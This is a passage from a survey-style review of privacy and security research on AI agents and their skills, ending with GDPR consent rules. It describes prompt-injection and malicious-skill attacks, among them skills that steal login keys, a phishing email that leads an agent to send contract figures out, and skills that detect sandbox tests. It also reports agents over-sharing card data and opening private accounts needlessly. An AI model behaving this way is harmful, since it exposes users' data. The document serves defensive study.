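An agent can also choose the right tools but pass too much data between them. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an agent app called Pokee. A user tells the agent to find a payment date in a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The tool that reads the file returns the complete record, and the agent puts all of it into the email, so the auditor also receives the card number and its security code.

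Here the user wanted an email to go to the auditor, so the recipient and the action are both right. Only the amount of data is wrong. Lin and colleagues, a team that shares three members with SkillScope's, define the over-exposed data as

*D*_OE = (*D*_trans \ (*D*_nec ∪ *D*_int)) ∩ *D*_total

*D*_total is everything the agent retrieved from the source, and *D*_trans is the part of it that reached the recipient. *D*_int is the data the user explicitly wanted to send, and *D*_nec is any other data the task would fail without. In the auditor's case, *D*_int contains the payment date and *D*_nec is empty, so the card number and security code are over-exposed. In another version of the example, the user asks for the date and the amount, so *D*_int also contains the amount.

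AgentRaft, the tool built on this definition, first maps which tools could supply data to which others, then finds every path from a tool that reads the user's data to a tool that sends data to a third party. For each path, it marks some fields of a test record as meant to be sent, and a model writes requests that ask for only those fields. AgentRaft then runs the agent and uses a form of taint tracking to follow the remaining fields, even if the agent rewords them. For each extra field that reached the recipient, three language models vote on whether the agent could have fulfilled the request without it.

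In tests on four agents with simulated versions of real tools, AgentRaft reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 paths. People confirmed 295 of the 319, a precision of 92.48%. The paper gives no recall for the whole process because nobody could list every over-exposing path in advance.

Voting clearly improved the judgements. On 263 data fields from one of the four agents, the best single model missed 22 over-exposed fields and wrongly flagged 8 necessary ones, while the panel missed 3 and wrongly flagged 4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the votes of nine models judging the relation between pairs of sentences carried about as much information as two independent votes, because the models made the same mistakes. AgentRaft's panel doesn't show that pattern. If its members' errors had been fully independent, a majority vote would have missed about 6 fields and wrongly flagged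 about 5, slightly more than the panel actually did. However, the sample is small, and the models may agree more often on ambiguous cases.

AgentRaft also ran on five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and found over-exposure on 759 of 2,337 tested paths (32.48%). The rate ranged from 10% of paths in data analysis to 47% on social platforms. The study counts a path if any of five requests caused over-exposure, and 26% of individual requests did.

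Neither figure is the share of everyday requests that leak data, because the test records contained sensitive fields and every request involved sending something. The team ran all five agents on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results are a fair comparison of the software around the model. That software made a considerable difference, with Claude Code over-exposing data on 12% of requests and Codex on 34%. The results are weaker evidence of how either product behaves on its usual model.

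### How the two standards differ

SkillScope flags an action if the request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. AgentRaft flags data only if the user didn't ask to send it and the task doesn't need it. The table applies both rules to three transfers.

| Request and transfer | SkillScope's rule | AgentRaft's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks for a graph, and the report goes to Telegram | Over-privileged | Over-exposed |
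| The user asks for a payment date to go to an auditor, and the whole record goes | Over-privileged only if the judge looks beyond the email itself to its contents | Card number and security code over-exposed |
| The user asks for a brighter photograph, and the photograph goes to an editing service | Depends on whether the request implies permission to upload | Acceptable |

Testing by removal can miss extra fields in an email that the task needs. In the auditor's case, removing the email makes the task fail because the auditor gets nothing, so the email counts as necessary. Only the authorisation check, which covers the source of the data as well as the action, could catch the extra fields. AgentRaft is the better test here because it checks each field separately.

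The risk in AgentRaft's more lenient rule is that it accepts any transfer a task needs, even one the user would have refused. Someone who asked for a brighter picture of a passport might rather keep the dull picture than have it uploaded. SkillScope's rule at least allows for that objection.

AgentRaft also has an advantage that it would lose in ordinary use. It fixes the fields that the imaginary user wants to share before a model writes the request. Software that checked real requests would have to infer those fields from the user's words, which would bring back the semantic boundary problem.

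*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) avoids some of that difficulty by considering mainly what the receiving tool needs. In its example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. An agent that passes on the hospital's name and address reveals a probable diagnosis to the weather service, which needs only the city. ToolMinimize intercepts the call and changes the location to "New York, NY", so the user still gets a forecast. In tests with three models from 2024, it reduced a measure of unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call remained valid for its tool.

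Rewriting the data in a transfer is often better than blocking the transfer, since the task can continue. But what a tool needs in order to work is only a rough guide to what the user needs. For example, ToolMinimize replaces revealing calendar event titles, such as one that names a couples' counsellor, with a generic word like "Appointment". The calendar works equally well with either title, but a user with four appointments that week may have wanted the descriptive one to tell them apart.

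## Following data while skills run, alone and together

To judge a transfer against the user's task, a monitor needs a record of what data left the machine and where it went, and an agent's answers don't provide one. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small agent summarise web pages containing planted instructions. In 95% of the runs that leaked data, the agent's answer looked harmless, so a monitor has to watch network traffic as well.

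Monitoring traffic alone is not enough, because an upload of a compressed password file can look much like an upload of a compressed photograph. The monitor also has to establish where the data came from, which taint tracking can do. Scanners apply taint tracking to a script's code, but they can't follow data once it passes through the agent. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that whatever a command prints, even an error message, enters the model's context. A complete tracker therefore has to follow data into the context and out again.

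### Replacing each secret with a marker

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, present SkillDetonate, a tool that runs a suspicious skill with an ordinary agent inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) and records what happens. It never gives the skill a real secret. When a program in the sandbox opens a file, the result depends on which file it is:

- For the skill's own files, the program receives the real contents.
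- For files that the tester has listed as sensitive, such as login keys, it receives a unique marker like #data7.
- For any other file, it receives a "file not found" error.

To see how a marker travels, suppose a weather skill has instructions to collect the user's login key and upload it in a "diagnostic report":

1. The user asks for a forecast, and the agent runs the skill's first script, which opens the key file. The sandbox returns #data7 and records which file the marker stands for.
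2. The script prints what it read, so #data7 enters the model's context. The model has never received the key, so if it later writes #data7 anywhere, that text must have come from the key file.
3. Following the skill's instructions, the agent writes #data7 into a report. The report now carries the mark.
4. A second script compresses the report. The characters "#data7" no longer appear in the result, but the sandbox has recorded that this program read a marked file and then wrote a new one, so it marks the new file too.
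5. A third program sends the compressed file to an outside address. The address is not on the tester's list of approved destinations, so SkillDetonate reports a leak.

In step 4, the sandbox records every request that programs make to the operating system to read a file, write one or start another program, and it uses these records to carry the mark from one file or program to the next. This works whether a program compresses or encrypts the data, because the sandbox doesn't need to decode it.

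SkillDetonate also reports a skill that writes outside approved folders, or that installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. This matters for attacks like ClawHavoc, in which a downloaded program stole the data. A skill can also write new instructions for the agent while it runs, so the sandbox passes those to the agent to include them in the test.

SkillDetonate's results depend heavily on the tester's judgement, both about which destinations to approve and about which files to list as sensitive. If an image-editing skill sends a provider's key to that provider, SkillDetonate will report a leak unless the tester has approved the provider's address. If the tester lists no ordinary documents, a skill that steals them would find none in the sandbox, and there would be no theft to observe.

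### Accuracy, and why the markers reduce false alarms

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on a benchmark of 150 malicious and 50 benign skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious versions and wrongly flagged 3 of the 150 benign versions (2%).

The researchers then switched off the markers, so that the tool judged each skill only by its final actions. Detection fell only slightly, to 95.8%, but false positives rose to 16% (24 of 150). As with a file scanner, this happens because many benign skills read a sensitive file and separately use the network, and only the markers can show that nothing from the file was sent.

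A difference of 14 percentage points in the false-positive rate is large when malicious skills are rare. In the earlier example of a marketplace with 10,000 skills, 190 of them malicious, SkillDetonate would raise about 184 true alarms and 196 false ones at the benchmark's error rates, so nearly half its alarms would be correct. Without markers, it would raise about 1,570 false alarms, and only a tenth of its alarms would be correct. But the false-positive rate is based on only 50 distinct benign skills and could easily be higher on a real marketplace.

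Detection was lower on real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues started with 703 from another benchmark and kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of these on average across the three forms, and 87.6% in their original form. If the 81 excluded skills counted as misses, the rate for the original form would be about 78%. Some exclusions are unavoidable, since a Linux sandbox can't run malware written for Macs.

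Cisco's file scanner caught 98.6% of the same 622 skills in their original form, more than SkillDetonate did, but its detection rate fell to about 10% on the disguised copies. A marketplace therefore has good reason to use both a file scan, which is quick and catches careless attackers, and a test run, which is harder to evade by changing how a skill looks.

A SkillDetonate run takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. Scanning the 67,453 skills that ClawHub listed in May 2026 would take about 119 days on one machine, or a little over a day on a hundred. A marketplace could run it on each new version of a skill, though it would be slow for a user waiting to install one.

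### Behaviour that never occurs during the test

Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read a harmful instruction but didn't carry it out, so the sandbox had nothing to record. This makes a cautious model a poor choice for testing skills. If it refuses to upload the user's keys, the skill passes, and someone whose agent uses a more obedient model may install the skill and lose data.

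In other cases the skill tried to act but lacked something it needed, such as a working remote server, an API key or an account. The remaining misses were runs that exceeded the limit of 900 seconds per skill. Malicious skills can also behave differently if they detect a test, and no sandbox can rule that out.

Ji and colleagues suggest building an agent that carries out every instruction in a skill, including those an ordinary agent would refuse. It would trigger more of the skill's harmful behaviour, but would also take actions that no real user's agent would.

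A different remedy is to design the test around the skill. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that organises files and contains a rule to send certain settings files away for "review". The rule would never apply in a test folder full of photographs. Their tool first has a language model work out which files, accounts and tools the skill might use. It then writes a plausible user request, creates suitable files and fake credentials, and sets up imitation services, such as a mock Gmail command, that record how the skill tries to use them. If a run fails because something is missing, the tool repairs the setup and tries again.

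Lan and Xiao's tool also treats a refusal as evidence. In one test, a skill that claimed to tidy up reports contained code to send the agent's login details to an outside server. The agent noticed and refused to run it, and no network request was made. The tool still labelled the skill "harmful blocked", because the record included the agent reading the harmful code. SkillDetonate's rules would have found no leak in such a run. Like SkillSentry, Lan and Xiao's tool has a separate label for inconclusive runs.

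On 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, this approach caught 44 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the benign ones. The best of six file scanners caught 35 and wrongly flagged 6. The sample is small, and many of the malicious skills came from research benchmarks rather than marketplaces. Lan and Xiao state that the method is not exhaustive, since a skill may respond to an input that nobody tried.

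An observed leak is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean run. A recorded path from a key file to an unknown address shows that the skill can leak the key, while a clean run shows only that nothing leaked under one set of requests, with one model, in one artificial environment.

### Leaks that no single skill causes

Test runs like these usually cover one skill at a time, but people install several. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies login keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service, on the assumption that they contain only diagnostic information. Each skill works as described. But if an agent runs the backup skill and then the debugging skill, perhaps because it followed instructions on a malicious web page, the user's keys become public.

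Failures of this kind are easy to produce in experiments. In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary business tasks and sets of skills that had each passed a security check. In 35.02% of 4,320 runs, the agent broke the task's rules. The share rose to 58.45% when they added a few more skills that they had designed to combine badly, each of which had also passed the check. These figures include unauthorised changes and unsafe code as well as leaks, and a single skill may have been enough to cause some of the violations.

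*Runaway Reaction* (2026) explains formally why checking each skill alone isn't enough. Let *G*(*s*) be the set of all action sequences that the capabilities of a skill *s* allow, using each capability at most once. If two skills *s*₁ and *s*₂ are installed together, the combined set *G*(*s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂) contains everything in *G*(*s*₁) and *G*(*s*₂), plus sequences that use capabilities from both. If the combined set is safe, each skill must be safe on its own. But two skills that are safe on their own may be unsafe together, because the extra sequences may be dangerous. For example, if one skill can only read mail and another can only send it, the combined set has four sequences: read, send, read then send, and send then read. "Read then send" can leak data, and neither skill allows it alone.

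The number of sequences also grows quickly, from 4 with two capabilities to 64 with four, so testing every combination of a user's skills soon becomes impractical. Researchers have instead looked for warning signs in the skills' files. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named one dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Invariant Labs' *toxic flow analysis* was an early attempt to find dangerous flows among MCP tools.

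The simplest method is to pool the capabilities of two skills and check them against a list of forbidden combinations. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this for ClawHub in *When Safe Skills Collide*. Their tool, SkillReact, looks for eight capabilities, such as reading files and making network connections, and ten forbidden combinations of them. Of 1,520 skills, 651 matched none of the ten combinations on their own. SkillReact flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills.

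Most of those alarms were false. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the team sampled 200 matches, which a person checked with help from two language models. After weighting the sample to represent all the matches, the team estimated that only 18.2% were real risks. A pair that can read a file and contact the internet is usually harmless, because nothing carries the file's contents from one skill to the other.

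### Mapping how data can pass between skills

Capability-flow graph analysis is meant to reduce these false alarms by checking whether data can pass from one skill to the next. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called KnotScryer. Two real ClawHub skills illustrate how it works: outlook-plus, which reads a user's email, and cold-email-engine, which sends email to any address.

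1. **Summarise each skill.** KnotScryer lists what the skill takes in, what it produces and what effects it has, along with the text or code that supports each entry. The summary of outlook-plus would list private email as an output, and that of cold-email-engine would list message text as an input and sending as an effect.
2. **Link outputs to inputs.** The tool draws a link only where the agent could plausibly hand data from one skill to another.
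3. **Search for forbidden paths.** Starting from private data, it follows the links. It abandons a path if something removes the sensitive content or requires explicit authorisation, and reports the path if it ends in an unauthorised network transfer.
4. **Check each candidate.** The tool places an artificial marker at the start of the path and replays the steps to see whether it reaches the end. A language model then judges whether one realistic task could connect the whole chain.

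The marker in step 4 moves only through the graph, so KnotScryer can check a path without running either skill. SkillDetonate's markers, by contrast, move through running software.

Most of the filtering happens in step 2. An output *o* of one skill connects to an input *i* of another only if four conditions hold:

(*o*, *i*) ∈ *E* ⇔ Compatible(*o*, *i*) ∧ Observable(*o*) ∧ Controllable(*i*) ∧ Evidenced(*o*, *i*)

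*E* is the set of links between skills. Compatible means the second skill can use the type of data the first produces. Observable means the agent can see the output, which excludes, for example, a security skill that writes its results to a private log. Controllable means the agent can supply the input, which excludes a skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have. Evidenced means the skills' own files support these claims. Outlook-plus and cold-email-engine meet all four conditions because the agent receives the text of the emails and can write the text of a new one.

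The team tested this pair on an agent with both skills installed. The inbox contained an email from a finance director listing contract amounts, and a phishing email asking for audit-related messages to be sent to the phisher's address. The user asked the agent only to check the mail and handle what was needed. The agent read both emails, then used cold-email-engine to send the contract amounts and vendor names to the phisher. When the team removed cold-email-engine and repeated the request, the agent refused to send anything. This suggests that the leak depended on having both skills, although it is a single case and the phishing email had named cold-email-engine.

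### How often the flagged combinations lead to harm

KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean. Not all 612 are leaks, because the search used four policies and only one concerns private data leaving. The others cover planted instructions, the spread of untrusted code, and false information saved in an agent's memory or settings.

To test the chains, the researchers planted harmful content where the first skill would read it and gave the agent a task that called for only that skill. They then checked whether the agent also used the last skill in the chain. Across three agent products and three models, with up to two attempts each, the agents carried out an average of 79.2% of the chains. With GLM-5.1, one of the models, the average was 85.6%, and only 0.5% of chains failed in all three products. Nearly every reported chain therefore worked in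 at least one product, though a particular user's agent might not carry it out.

Simpler methods produced far more false alarms. The team compared KnotScryer with two of them on 1,062 popular skills:

| Method | What it connects | Connections or chains found | Carried out with GLM-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk tags | Skills with matching risk labels | 829,462 connections | 16.5% of 500 sampled, averaged over three products |
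| Data types only | Outputs and inputs of compatible types | 1,047,207 connections | 18.2% of 500 sampled, averaged over three products |
| KnotScryer | Outputs the agent can see and inputs it can supply | 13 chains | All 13, in at least one product |

The comparison somewhat favors KnotScryer, because a language model had already removed implausible chains from its list and the last column holds it to a more lenient standard. But the four conditions clearly help. Without the requirement that the agent can see the output, KnotScryer reported 126 chains instead of 13, and agents carried out only 40% of them. Without the requirement that the agent can supply the input, it reported 103, and agents carried out 33%.

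Every test included an attack, so these percentages don't measure an ordinary user's chance of losing data. Estimates of how common risky combinations are also depend heavily on the method. With an additional assumption about how matches overlap, SkillReact's audited results imply that about 4% of pairs are risky, or about 8 of the 190 pairs among 20 randomly chosen skills. KnotScryer's 612 chains come from a collection with more than 92 million possible pairs, which would make even one risky pair among those 20 skills very unlikely. The two teams used different definitions of risk, and KnotScryer limits how many links it draws and how far it searches. The true figure for leaks probably lies between the two estimates, but neither study shows where.

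A graph can also miss leaks. KnotScryer follows only data that the agent passes between skills, so it doesn't cover data that skills exchange through shared files or environment variables. It would probably miss the backup and debugging skills, which communicate through a shared folder. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous chains to compare its results with, so its recall is unknown.

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner does cover shared files and environment variables. On 1,325 sets of skills from a benchmark, it identified risky sets with 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall. Among 1,587 real skills from popular code repositories, it found just two problems that involved more than one skill. In one, a skill that retrieves past conversations could pass them to a skill that posts messages on Slack. The researchers confirmed both problems with test attacks. The small number could mean such leaks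 are rare among popular skills, or that real ones are harder to recognise than those in the benchmark.

The best time to run a graph check is when someone adds a skill, because the agent's software then has a record of the other installed skills, which a marketplace usually lacks. SkillReact includes a check of this kind that takes less than a millisecond, so speed isn't an obstacle to the simplest version. If the check finds a dangerous path, the user can leave out one of the two skills or have the software require approval for the step that connects them.

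### What only a live monitor can establish

Before installation, a sandbox run can prove that a skill leaks data under some conditions, and a graph can show that a set of skills makes a leak possible. Neither can determine whether a particular message contains the right data for the right person. That depends on the user's latest request, the address the skill contacts, and the skill's instructions as of its latest update, all of which can be known only when the agent is about to send the message.

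A live monitor can check them at that moment. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a gate between the agent and the network that compares each outgoing transfer with requirements approved in advance, including who may receive data, what may be sent and how much. In the mail example, the gate could stop the contract amounts even though both skills were working normally, as long as the approved requirements didn't include the phisher's address. In the team's own tests with three agent products, the gate let through no malicious skills and blocked no benign ones. Those perfect scores are unlikely to last in everyday use, where someone has to write correct requirements for each task. The monitors also can't record anything that happens outside their view.

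A simple list of approved addresses can be effective. Lan and colleagues found that it blocked every leak in 30 attempts, while warning the model not to follow instructions from web pages still let data out in two-thirds of runs. The list works because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. But their attacker used an address that was obviously not on the list, and the list can't stop an agent from sending too much data to an approved recipient.

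A live monitor can use taint tracking to check the data being sent as well as the address it is going to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes CaMeL, a system that separates planning a task from processing the data. A special program runs the plan, records which values each new value depends on, and checks the rules whenever the agent calls a tool. If the text of an email came from a confidential contract, CaMeL can apply the contract's restrictions to the email.

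Tracking data is harder in everyday use than in a sandbox. SkillDetonate can give a skill a placeholder such as #data7 instead of a real key because the skill's task doesn't need to succeed in a test. A user who asks about a contract needs the agent to read it, and once the contract is in the model's context, anything the model writes afterwards might draw on it. A conservative monitor therefore has to treat all later output as confidential. If an agent reads the contract in the morning and looks up a restaurant in the afternoon, the monitor may block the search.

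Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using a simulation without real language models. They divided tasks of 20 tool calls among several agents, made some of the calls sensitive, and measured the share of calls that ended up with a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing every message through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links, because the coordinator picked up labels from everything it passed on.

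Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, as did giving all the sensitive calls to a few of them. But if every pair of agents is directly linked, the monitor has to watch 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. No arrangement eliminated the problem, because labels in the simulation could spread but never disappear. Gregory and colleagues conclude that live systems also need a safe way to remove labels, for example when a summary no longer contains anything confidential. Software can make some of those decisions by rule, and the user can make others, as in GAAP, which tracks data flows so that it can ask for permission.

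## What users must be told for consent to be informed

A monitor that asks the user to approve a transfer helps only if the user knows enough to decide. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains each condition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

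### When a click on "allow" counts as consent

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and another is often a better fit. When image-lab uploads a photograph for editing, the provider can probably rely on its contract with the user, since it can't edit a picture it hasn't received. A contract is not enough for health data and other specially protected categories, so an outside service that receives medical records from a skill may need explicit consent, meaning an express statement of agreement. Under the Board's guidelines, even consent cannot justify collecting data that the stated purpose does not require.

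Clicking "allow" is an affirmative action, so it normally meets the condition that consent be unambiguous. The other conditions for consent are harder to meet.

Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. The Board gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users switch on location tracking and accept targeted advertising. Editing needs neither, so the consent is invalid. Consent to an image skill that set the same conditions would also be invalid. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so a company that gives its staff an agent usually needs a different legal basis for processing their data.

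Specific consent requires a separate choice for each purpose. If a provider wants to edit a photograph and also train a model on it, one "allow" button for both is not enough. Vague purposes such as "improving users' experience" are usually not specific enough either.

For consent to be informed, the person must know at least who the controller is (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data), what type of data it will use and for what purpose, and that they can withdraw their consent. A prompt that reads "Allow network access?" gives none of this information. In some cases the person must also be told more, such as the risks of sending data to a country without adequate protection.

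Under Article 7, the controller must also be able to prove that it obtained consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The Board gives the example of a ticket seller that collects consent with one click but makes customers phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it. A skill that users can approve with a click but can stop only by editing a settings file would probably fail this requirement for the same reason.

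An "allow" button can still stop a theft even if it doesn't produce valid consent. The legal duty falls on the controller rather than on the user who clicked. But the company that receives the data often didn't design the prompt, and may be relying on one it has never seen.

The user's consent also covers only the user's own data. If a weather skill uploads an address book, the user cannot consent for the people listed in it, except in special cases such as a parent acting for a young child.

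Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection and privacy law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking for cookie consent again. The European Parliament did not yet have a position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), so this was still a proposal.

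### What data protection authorities have said about agents

In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, warned that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. It also warned that agents may process more personal information than their instructions require, and that their complexity can make it harder for people to find out what happens to their data. Organisations that develop or deploy agents remain responsible for complying with the law. In February the Dutch authority warned about highly autonomous agents with broad access to a system, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

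The Spanish authority, the AEPD, went into the most detail. AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, also from February, is guidance for organisations that use agents. If an agent sends personal data to recipients that the organisation hadn't originally planned for, the organisation must tell people who they are. The AEPD also suggests several measures that go beyond the legal minimum:

- Require an express action by the user before data goes to a third party or leaves in bulk.
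- Let people consent separately by category of data, type of processing and recipient.
- Show people where their data is going in real time.

Sometimes a better design avoids the disclosure. In one of the AEPD's examples, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, which contains everyone else's data, or ask the organiser about that one name.

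In October, the AEPD urged individual users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review what agents keep in their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises a number of global technology companies on behalf of the EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, it disclosed that it had been in contact with some of them about agents and the training of AI models. Because consent must be specific to a purpose, someone who lets an agent search their messages for a flight number has not thereby agreed to have a model trained on those messages.

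### What a useful disclosure contains

Article 13 of the GDPR lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them, whatever legal basis it uses. This list is longer than the Board's minimum for informed consent and overlaps with it, but neither includes everything a user would want to know.

| Item | Board's minimum for consent | Article 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which data | Type of data | Not listed |
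| Which recipient | The controller, and any other controller that will rely on the same consent | The controller, and the recipients or categories of recipients |
| For what purpose | Purpose of each operation | Purposes and legal basis |
| Whether it is optional | Not listed | Whether the person has to provide the data, and what happens if they don't |
| How long it is kept | Not listed | Storage period, or the criteria that determine it |
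| How to withdraw | That the right exists | That the right exists, if the controller relies on consent |

The right to withdraw is of little use without instructions, and the Board expects controllers to explain how to exercise it. A disclosure for an agent should also identify whose data it is, since a user's files are full of other people's details. (The subject is one of the five parameters of contextual integrity, but it appears in neither list.)

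The Board accepts layered notices, which put the essentials first and the details behind a link, so this information doesn't all have to fit on one screen. But the controller will struggle to show that the person was informed if its identity or the purpose appears only in a lower layer. For a prompt, it makes sense to put the data, recipient, purpose and choice on top, with a short mention of withdrawal, and the storage period and full instructions underneath.

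Suppose image-lab uses an invented provider called PhotoCo, and the user has asked the agent to brighten a picture. A vague notice would be:

> This skill may access external services.

A specific one would be:

> To brighten beach.jpg, image-lab will send the photo and your PhotoCo key to PhotoCo, an outside editing service. The photo shows other people, and the file records where you took it. PhotoCo says in its privacy policy that it uses photos only for editing and deletes them after 30 days. You can refuse, and the photo will stay on your computer unedited. In the image-lab settings, you can stop future uploads or ask PhotoCo to delete this photo.

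The vague notice would be equally true of a skill that uploaded the user's passwords. Because it says "may", the user also can't tell whether anything will be sent this time. The specific notice lets the user object to a particular detail, such as the location. PhotoCo doesn't need the location to brighten the picture, so the software should remove it before the upload instead of asking the user to accept it.

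If the user refuses consent, the photograph stays on the computer. Withdrawing consent after the upload doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful, but PhotoCo would then have to stop any processing based on consent, and delete the data if it had no other legal basis for keeping it.

### Where the information comes from

The publisher can declare the facts in the PhotoCo notice, a scanner can extract some of them from the skill's files, and a monitor can record others from actual traffic.

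| Origin | What it can supply | How it can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher's declaration | Purpose, storage period, whether the data is optional | The publisher may lie, forget a debugging feature, or fail to update the declaration after a change |
| Analysis of the skill's files | Data the skill can read, addresses it can contact, conditions for sending | It may miss instructions downloaded later and data that passes through the agent, or report code that never runs |
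| Observation of traffic | Address actually contacted, time and amount, and the data itself if the monitor can read or track it | It covers only what has happened so far, and the address may belong to a hosting company that serves many customers |

These origins are not interchangeable. The user has to rely on PhotoCo's word or an outside audit for the claim that PhotoCo deletes photographs after 30 days. But a declaration is poor evidence that the skill sends only the photograph, which a monitor can check directly.

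Disagreements between sources are often the most useful thing to show. If image-lab's publisher declares one recipient and the monitor records two, the user should see the second address and a warning that the publisher didn't mention it. The AEPD recommends that organisations do a similar check by verifying that an agent's internal and external data flows match the declared ones. A disclosure should also give the source of each fact, as the PhotoCo notice does when it cites the privacy policy, because "PhotoCo deletes photos" and "PhotoCo promises to delete photos" deserve different amounts of trust.

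### How accurate declarations have been

Apple's and Google's app stores ask developers to declare what data their apps collect, then show the answers to users as a label. In 2023 Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and judged nearly 80% of the labels false or misleading. Developers supply both the labels and the policies, so the comparison couldn't show which was right. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined iPhone apps themselves and found that most of those labelled as collecting no data contained tracking code.

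Actions, which let customised versions of ChatGPT call outside services, are a closer precedent for skills. *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (Jaff et al., 2024) compared the data that Actions collected with their privacy policies and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. These results are old and concern other kinds of software, but carelessness, haste and sometimes dishonesty can lead skill publishers to get declarations wrong too.

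Agent directories have different disclosure rules. The Agent Skills format has no dedicated field for recipients or storage periods. ClawHub also lets publishers declare credentials and add notes. For connectors and apps, which usually involve a company's server, the rules Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 called for a privacy policy. A policy can include storage details that can't be found in a skill's files, but it usually describes a whole service rather than the one transfer the user needs to know about.

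### Labels that the agent reads

The agent can read a disclosure too, and may choose a less intrusive way to do the task before the user has to decide anything. *PRIVACYSKILLS* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels on skills have this effect. Each task required one missing piece of personal information. To book a ride from an airport, for example, the agent had to find the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. All three would give the same terminal, so the agent didn't need to open the account.

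The team wrote 55 such tasks and ran them on five open-weight models, with 3,300 completed runs per model in each condition. In some conditions, a label beside each skill rated its intrusiveness as "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public page or "extreme" for the private account. In some, the agent was also instructed to prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient.

| Guidance | Runs that opened the confidential source |
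| --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% |
| Instruction only | 28.9% |
| Labels only | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | 14.9% |
| Instruction, with the top and bottom labels swapped | 33.8% |

The instruction did little on its own, and labels helped somewhat. Together they halved the use of confidential sources, more than the sum of their separate effects. The labels probably identified which source was intrusive and the instruction led the models to act on that information, although the experiment can't confirm this. Even with both, the models opened a private account for no benefit in about one run in seven.

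When the labels were swapped so that the private account was marked "minimal", agents opened it more often than they did with no guidance at all. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b opened confidential sources in 17.7% of runs, up from 8.3% with the instruction alone, and NVIDIA's model showed a similar rise in percentage points. The other three models changed little, apparently because they gave more weight to the skills' descriptions. This matters for marketplaces because a publisher who wants an agent to open private accounts has a reason to write a false label, so someone else has to check it.

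Agents were also much less careful when they couldn't ask the user. Without guidance, the average rose from 30% to 45% when the user was unavailable. For gpt-oss-120b, the most cautious model when the user was present, it rose from 10% to 42%. This matters for agents that work unattended, though the study didn't test whether labels help in that situation.

Legal sensitivity predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Mistral's model, for example, opened confidential sources in about 52% of runs involving health or sexual orientation, which get special protection under the GDPR, but in only about 8% of runs involving location or private communications. With only five tasks per category, these differences could easily reflect the particular tasks. The experiment measured what the agent read, not what it sent. Limiting what the agent reads is still a good safeguard, because a skill can't leak data,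 such as a passport number, from the agent's context if the data never entered it.

### Machine-readable records of consent

Controllers have to prove consent, and users may later want to know what they agreed to. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes records that software could keep for a related purpose, when one agent accepts the terms of another agent or service. The proposal has three parts:

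1. A PolicyDocument contains the service's terms as separate clauses, each of which permits, prohibits or requires something. It has a version number and a hash, so that anyone can detect a change.
2. A ConsentRecord contains the calling agent's response to every clause, including whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept some clauses and dispute others, and the service then blocks only the functions that the disputed clauses govern.
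3. An AdherenceEvent records each later action, the clause that applies to it, and the agent's reason for going ahead, stopping or referring the matter to someone else.

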